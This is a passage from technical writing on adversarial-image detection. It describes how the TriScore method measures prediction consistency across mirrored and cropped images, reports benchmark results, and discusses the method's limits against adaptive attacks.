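A detector can also compare its results on slightly different versions of the same image. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) runs a classifier on the original image, its mirror image and a crop that keeps 90% of the width and height. It then measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and 0.10 if the original gives 90% "dog" and 10% "cat" while the mirror image gives 50% for each.

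TriScore combines this measure with an energy score and an estimate of how easily a small change in the features would alter the classifier's decision. It gives more weight to whichever signal is unusually high for the input. In tests with four ImageNet classifiers, it had a higher average AUROC on adversarial images than any of 15 other detectors and came first in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and classifier.

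All of these attacks targeted the classifier and, as Gursoy and Mansard state, did not adapt to TriScore. An attacker who also targeted the detector could search for an image on which the classifier's predictions stay consistent across the three versions. Gursoy and Mansard also warn that mirroring and cropping may change the meaning of digits or text, so an ordinary image can fail the consistency check. TriScore doesn't use a density, and its results provide no evidence that comparing log-likelihoods across mirrored or cropped images would stop the evasions described earlier.
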